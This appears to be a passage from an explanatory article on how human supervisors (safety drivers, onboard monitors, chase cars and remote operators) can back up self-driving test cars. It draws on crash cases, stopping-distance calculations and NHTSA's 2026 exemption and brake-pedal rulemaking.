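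Taking over early is the better rule on public roads, because waiting leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash. Engineers then can't observe what the car would have done, but they can recover much of that information by simulating the next few seconds. The simulation is less reliable the earlier the driver steps in, because engineers have to predict other people's behavior further ahead. When they need to see exactly how a dangerous maneuver ends, they can stage it on a closed track with a dummy instead of a cyclist.

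A driver who takes over early should also do so gently, since they can usually slow down lightly and stay in the lane, which gives the people behind time to respond. The 2018 motorcycle crash shows why drivers who are told to take over when in doubt also need to practice what to do next.

### Should the car ever ignore a person?

The earlier case for warning a safety driver rather than blocking the steering still holds, because a prototype can't reliably tell when it has better information than the driver. But the motorcycle crash is a good argument for letting a car overrule even a trained driver. If Waymo's account is right, the software had detected the motorcycle and the driver was unaware of it, so a car that blocked the lane change would have prevented the injury. A blind-spot warning that stays on after a takeover could alert the driver to a motorcycle without blocking the steering.

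A passenger in a driverless car has no training, may not be watching the road, and might grab the wheel as a joke or in a panic. In January 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, with no supervisor in the car. The cars are Model Ys that still have a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla North's *Don’t Touch the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a video of an early ride, tugging on the wheel brought up the warning "Do not touch the steering wheel" and did not change the car's course. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* also describes a software lockout that ignores a passenger's attempts to steer.

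Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* prohibit passengers from sitting in the driver's seat or trying to take control with the wheel or pedals. But according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), the car is designed to leave autonomous mode and park if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or someone opens a door. A uniformed police officer or firefighter can also get access to the controls by showing identification to an exterior camera for a Tesla employee to verify.

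It makes sense to treat a passenger's request to stop differently from an attempt to steer. A controlled stop is usually safe even if the passenger is mistaken, while a sudden turn could put the car into oncoming traffic. A passenger who sees a danger the software has missed should be able to ask for a stop without unbuckling their seat belt.

If a company uses the same car for supervised tests and driverless rides, the lockout could stay on by mistake and leave the safety driver with a steering wheel that doesn't work. The car should therefore respond to the manual controls by default, and turn on the lockout only after confirming that the driver's seat is empty. Before each supervised shift, the driver should check on a closed lot that both the wheel and the brake override the ADS.

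All seven companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* inquiry in 2026 also said their cars can reject bad advice from remote staff. But a car that asks for help because it is uncertain has little basis for recognizing a wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The NTSB found that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

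## Can someone without a brake pedal act as the backup?

A supervisor in the passenger seat, a following car or a distant office usually has no brake pedal, so they have to send the test car a command and rely on the car to carry it out. Whether that works depends on what the supervisor can see, which commands they can give, how long a command takes to reach the brakes, and how hard the car then brakes.

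### How much a late or gentle stop costs

At 20 m/s (45 mph), each extra half second before the brakes engage adds 10 meters to the stopping distance. The braking rate can matter even more. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 25 meters, while a gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes about 67 meters. At 20 m/s, the car covers that 42-meter difference in 2.1 seconds, so a button that only stops the car gently adds about as much distance as a supervisor who responds two seconds late.

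The delays in this table are assumptions. Each is the time from the first sign of danger until the brakes engage, in a car traveling at 20 m/s.

| Supervisor and command | Delay | Braking | Distance to stop | Result with an obstacle 55 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver with a foot over the brake | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 55 m | Stops just short |
| Passenger-seat monitor, emergency stop | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 55 m | Stops just short |
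| Passenger-seat monitor, gentle stop | 1.5 s | 3 m/s² | 97 m | Hits it at 35 mph |
| Chase-car supervisor, emergency stop | 2.0 s | 8 m/s² | 65 m | Hits it at 28 mph |
| Remote operator, emergency stop | 2.5 s | 8 m/s² | 75 m | Hits it at 40 mph |
| Remote operator, gentle stop | 2.5 s | 3 m/s² | 117 m | Hits it at 43 mph |

A stop button that brakes gently is especially unsuitable for a supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake. If the ADS normally brakes at 3 m/s² and the button also commands 3 m/s², the supervisor has none of the time to react that the driver had in the earlier examples. By the time the supervisor can tell that the car has not begun to slow, pressing the button can no longer prevent the crash.

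Hard stops carry their own risks, including injuries to test drivers and collisions from behind. A supervisor therefore needs one control for an emergency stop and another for pulling over when there is time. The two should feel different so that a frightened person doesn't press the wrong one.

### The monitor in the passenger seat

In 2021, Pony.ai and Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, both put safety monitors in the passenger seat. A monitor there sees nearly everything a driver would. With a hand resting on the stop button, the monitor should be able to respond about as quickly as a driver with a foot over the brake.

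A button's weakness is that it offers so few choices. Tesla also used passenger-seat monitors when it launched a paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars. Within a day, NHTSA had contacted the company about online videos that appeared to show one car using the wrong lane and another speeding, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

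A stop button is a poor remedy for either error. A car that stops in the wrong lane remains there, possibly with traffic coming toward it. A speeding car only needs to slow down a little, and a monitor who can only order a full stop in traffic may let it keep speeding. A driver would steer slightly to correct the first error and brake lightly to correct the second.

The car also has to keep steering while it stops, because the monitor can't. In the earlier example of a 300-meter-radius curve, an unsteered car at 45 mph crossed the lane marking after about 22 meters, and even an emergency stop takes 25 meters. A stop button that cuts power to the ADS could therefore send the car out of its lane. But a button that only sends a request to the ADS will fail when the ADS computer freezes. Engineers can avoid both problems by having the button command the brakes directly while a separate, simpler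 controller keeps the car in its lane until it stops.

A second brake pedal, like the one many driving instructors have, would give the monitor more control than a button does. The monitor could brake lightly or hard, using a movement that any driver already knows, but still could not steer.

### The shuttle that stopped and was hit anyway

A minor collision in Las Vegas on November 8, 2017, shows what can happen when stopping is the only action within an attendant's reach. A self-driving shuttle was carrying the public for the first day on a 0.6-mile loop downtown. The French company Navya had built it without a steering wheel or pedals. Keolis, a public-transport company, operated it with an attendant aboard. According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, a delivery truck backed into the shuttle.

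The attendant had two ways to intervene. Emergency stop buttons on the wall turned off the motor, applied three types of brakes and switched on the hazard lights. A handheld controller could steer the shuttle and sound its horn, but it was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the passenger compartment.

The shuttle detected the truck 45 meters away and began slowing at 30 meters. Its software made it stop 3 meters from any obstacle in its path. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button when the shuttle was 3.1 meters from the truck and moving at less than 1 mph, so the button made almost no difference.

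The truck kept backing up. The attendant and the passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tire hit it. Nobody was hurt.

Eleven seconds is far longer than any safety driver has in a silent failure at city speed. If the attendant had been holding the controller and had taken 4 seconds to check behind him and switch to manual mode, he would have had 7 seconds left. At a walking pace of 1 m/s, he could have backed the shuttle up 7 meters, assuming the road behind was clear. He might first have had to undo the emergency stop, which had turned off the motor. Sounding the horn would have been quicker than backing up.

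The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode wasn't intended for emergencies. Keolis confirmed that this was its policy. Yet when the company applied to import the shuttle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be able to take control if needed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's decision to back into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control in an emergency as a contributing factor. It also found that the attendant couldn't easily get to the controller, which made it harder for him to use the horn. Afterward, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

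The attendant saw the danger and reacted to it, so better training or closer attention would not have changed much. He needed a control he could reach. A horn button beside the stop button would have been cheap to add, and the designers could have seen the need for it by asking what an attendant would do if another vehicle approached the stationary shuttle.

### Following in a chase car

Chase cars followed Tesla's robotaxis in January 2026, when the company began offering rides in Austin with no supervisor aboard. A person in a chase car can easily see whether the car ahead drifts, signals or stops at a red light. The chase car also keeps other traffic from rear-ending the test car.

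The view of the road just ahead of the test car is much worse. Suppose the chase car follows directly behind at 20 m/s, with the supervisor's eyes 40 meters (2 seconds) behind the test car's rear bumper. If the test car is 1.85 meters wide and 5 meters long, the strip of road it hides is about 3 meters wide at 20 meters in front of it. If the supervisor's eyes are 1.2 meters above the road and the test car's roof is at 1.45 meters, anyone there shorter than about 1.6 meters is completely hidden.

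The supervisor would therefore lose sight of a child walking across the road about 1.5 meters, or roughly one second at walking speed, before the child reached the middle of the test car's path. They could remember the child and order a stop, but could not see whether the child had turned back. Driving in the next lane would improve the view but leave the test car's rear exposed.

The supervisor also needs a way to stop the test car. Without a radio link to its brakes, a person in a chase car can help after a crash but can't prevent one. Like a monitor's button, the link should work even if the ADS has frozen. Someone other than the supervisor should drive the chase car, because the driver has to watch the gap ahead and be ready to brake whenever the test car does.

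Traffic can separate the chase car from the test car. If a light turns red between them, the test car continues without a supervisor unless it detects the loss of contact and pulls over. A chase car therefore suits short routes at moderate speeds better than dense city traffic.

### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. NHTSA used both terms in a letter about an exemption for Zoox's demonstration rides.

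Waymo's remote workers assist the car, as in the Austin school bus case. Because the car does its own driving and waits for an answer, a slow connection usually only causes a delay. But remote assistance doesn't protect against a silent failure, in which the car sends no request for help.

To catch a silent failure, a remote operator would have to watch the car continuously and be able to stop it, and delays in the connection would leave less time to do so. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. At 20 m/s, the video shows the car 4 meters behind its actual position, and the car travels 6 meters during the full delay. In the earlier braking examples, this delay would reduce the time left after brake lag from about 1.1 to 0.8 seconds at 30 mph, and from about 1.8 to 1.5 seconds at 45 mph.

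An operator who watches several cars loses much more time, and a faster network can't reduce that delay. If the operator looks at four screens in turn for one second each, a new hazard can go unseen for up to 3 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 60 meters.

Remote driving depends on the connection even more, because the person has to steer through it. Staff at Navya's control center in Lyon, France, could watch live video from the Las Vegas shuttle and were technically able to drive it. The shuttle's top speed was only 16 mph, but the company never drove it remotely because the network delay would have made that unsafe, according to the NTSB.

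The car also needs a rule for lost connections. Navya's handheld controller applied the emergency brake when the attendant released its control button, and a remote version could brake whenever the signal stops. Braking hard at every brief interruption may cause rear-end collisions, but a car that tolerates a half-second interruption travels 10 meters at 45 mph with nobody in control. At 8 mph it travels less than 2 meters, so remote driving is much easier to justify at low speed.

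### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Remote drivers have crashed even at low speed. In May 2026, Tesla unredacted its crash reports to NHTSA, which showed that two of its robotaxis had crashed in Austin while remote operators were driving them. O'Kane (2026) reported in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* that each car had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. A few months earlier, Tesla had told lawmakers that it allowed this kind of remote driving.

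Electrek (2026) described both crashes. In July 2025, an ADS would not move forward, and the monitor asked for support. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

Electrek also reported a third crash, in Houston, for which Tesla listed the driver as remote. That makes three such crashes among the 22 that Tesla had reported for its automated driving system by July 2026. This seems a large share, since remote operators presumably drive only occasionally, but nobody can calculate their crash rate without knowing how far they drove. The 22 also include crashes that other drivers caused. EVwire, which reproduced the first 17 reports, noted several in which another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla.

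Stopping distance alone probably doesn't explain the two Austin crashes. At 9 mph, hard braking takes about 1 meter and even gentle braking takes less than 3. An extra 0.3 seconds of network delay adds 1.2 meters. The operators may have misjudged where the curb and barricade were, which is easy to do through cameras, or may have pressed the accelerator too hard. The published summaries don't give enough detail to tell.

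The July car was stopped when its monitor asked for help, and the failure was harmless until the remote operator crashed the car. If the monitor was in the driver's seat, as O'Kane reported, the monitor had a direct view of the curb and a working brake. Handing the driving to someone with a worse view makes sense only when nobody aboard can drive.

Tesla could also keep an independent obstacle detector running during remote driving, so that the car brakes before it hits a fence. But a car may need remote help because it has mistaken something harmless, such as a plastic bag, for an obstacle, and a detector that always blocks movement would keep it stuck. The car could instead limit the remote driver to about 2 mph whenever the detector senses something nearby. At that speed, a remote driver with a total delay of 1.5 seconds can stop the car within about 1.4 meters.

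### Zoox's vehicle without pedals

Monitors and remote operators matter more when a vehicle has no driving controls. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or brake pedal, and the company took four years to become legally able to carry paying passengers.

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check them afterward. Zoox labeled its vehicle as compliant in 2022. Three NHTSA employees inspected it in Las Vegas in 2024 and recorded apparent violations of eight standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that one of the problems was the missing brake pedal. NHTSA had changed the relevant rules in 2022, so the missing steering wheel was not one of the problems.

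Zoox applied for an exemption in August 2025. The company left out the brake pedal because a human would never drive the vehicle, according to NHTSA's summary in *Zoox* (2026), a request for public comment on the application. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from parts of eight standards, including the one for brakes, from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. It accepted that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard.

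Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year under the exemption. Its demonstration fleet had 105, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The exemption does not immediately permit every operation Zoox may want, because NHTSA will issue operating authorizations that it can expand as the technology matures. Carscoops (2026) reported that all of Zoox's remote operators must be based in the United States.

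### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla took a different approach with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. In June 2026, Tesla was testing Cybercabs in Austin with a monitor in the right-hand seat. That person was in the same position as the monitors of 2021, except that they couldn't move to a driver's seat with working controls if the car broke down.

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* reported that more than 40 cars entered service, each with an emergency button that stops the car immediately and connects the passenger to an operator. Passengers can press the button if they happen to see a danger, but they can't act as the backup while reading a message in a car that gives no warning.

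Tesla certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal standards, rather than seeking an exemption. NHTSA opened an audit on the day of the launch. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, and the agency will consider how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to the car. Self-certification avoids the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that comes with an exemption, so the outcome will affect how quickly Tesla can expand.

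NHTSA's audit concerns whether the car complies with the standards, not whether its software drives safely. The audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and NHTSA had apparently not announced a result by early December 2026.

Crash reports give a little evidence about how Cybercabs drive. By mid-November 2026, NHTSA's data contained eight Cybercab crashes, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* says that four of them involved cars without manual controls in Austin, and that all four happened at 5 mph or less and caused no injuries. In August, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole. In September, one carrying a passenger crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb at up to 3 mph. In the other two crashes, other vehicles hit stationary Cybercabs.

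The other four crashes involved prototypes with steering wheels and human test drivers, and one happened at 53 mph in Philadelphia. The prototypes were used on faster roads. Tesla also redacted the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault or whether the drivers intervened. The crashes therefore don't show that a car with a driver and controls is less safe than a car without controls.

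AutoGuide noted that Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury per million miles. Other cars also drove most of those miles, since the Cybercab had been carrying passengers for only about six weeks.

### The proposal to drop the brake-pedal rule

NHTSA has regarded the pedal requirement as an obstacle for years. NHTSA (2019) used the manual brake control as its first example in a notice about regulatory barriers to automated vehicles. The agency's proposal of June 26, 2026, would remove the requirement for vehicles without manual driving controls, so they would no longer need an exemption for their brakes. Cars that keep a steering wheel and pedals would still have to meet the existing rules.

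Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes one provision that matters for supervision. It would require systems aboard the vehicle to control the brakes. A company could not build a car that brakes only on commands from outside and so would have no brakes whenever it lost its connection.

Under the second provision, engineers testing a car without a pedal would measure stopping distance from the moment the ADS sends an electronic braking command, rather than from the moment a driver's foot applies force to the pedal. The permitted distance stays the same.

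Neither measurement includes the time needed to recognize a hazard. In the earlier example of a 55-meter stop from 45 mph, the test would cover the 25 meters of braking but not the 30 meters before it. A licensing test covers some of that judgment for a human driver, but the federal brake standard has no equivalent for software. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA acknowledged that the change ensures only that a car can stop when commanded, and said it was developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in traffic.

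The proposal also leaves open how a passenger would stop the car. According to Thubron's *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal*, NHTSA thinks passengers should have some way to do so but does not plan to require a particular control. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* quotes a footnote in which the agency takes "no position at this time" on how the ADS should respond to a passenger's request. The Drive argued that a rule removing the pedal was the natural place to settle this.

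NHTSA extended the July 27 comment deadline by 30 days. When it announced the Cybercab audit in September, it said that it expected to finish its updates in the coming months and that the existing standards would remain in force until then.

### Does a finished car need a pedal?

The makers argue that a pedal is useful only to someone who is supposed to drive, which a robotaxi passenger is not. A pedal within reach could also cause harm. Crowell & Moring note that a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the ADS, and Thubron adds that it could give passengers the illusion that they control the car. An accidental pedal press reportedly led to the 2018 Waymo minivan crash.

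The Volvo experiments support the makers on this point. Passengers would surely do worse than participants whose task was to supervise the car, so giving passengers a brake pedal would add very little protection.

Removing the brake pedal is reasonable if the software no longer needs a person to correct it, but federal rules do not yet require a company to prove that. Critics say regulators should require this proof before they allow the pedal to be removed. According to Axios, NHTSA acknowledged in its Zoox decision that its authority is limited and that no performance requirements exist for automated driving. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, has argued that companies should not operate unproven technology on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable. It was commenting on AV STEP, a proposed voluntary federal oversight program for automated vehicles, which it wanted to be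 mandatory. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, on the same day it proposed the brake rule, because it expected few companies to take part.

NHTSA's main answer is that it can investigate defects, order recalls and adjust Zoox's authorizations. These powers are substantial, but defect investigations and recalls usually begin after something has gone wrong on the road. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up the first performance standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox's two-year exemption could expire before the consortium finishes its work.

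The two sides disagree more about evidence of safety than about pedals. Passengers don't need a brake pedal if the company has shown that its car rarely makes a dangerous mistake. Without that evidence, the car needs a trained driver, because a pedal for passengers isn't enough.

### Temporary controls for test cars

A company that plans to sell a car without pedals can still put pedals in its test cars. Tesla, for example, has built Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels, which the finished product leaves out. The prototype differs slightly from the final car, but the cameras, computers and software can be the same. Engineers can test the differences, such as the electronic brake commands, on a closed track.

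If a vehicle's shape makes a conventional driver's seat impractical, the company can equip it with portable controls. The Las Vegas shuttle already had a steering controller, which attendants used to load the shuttle onto a tow truck. For supervision at city speeds, the controller would need a pressure-sensitive brake control, a wired connection, and a fixed mount facing the road so that the supervisor never has to look for it.

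Before removing the controls, the company should show how often the car would have crashed without its driver. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one such crash per million miles, it would need about 3 million supervised miles in which no such crash happened and the driver never had to prevent one.
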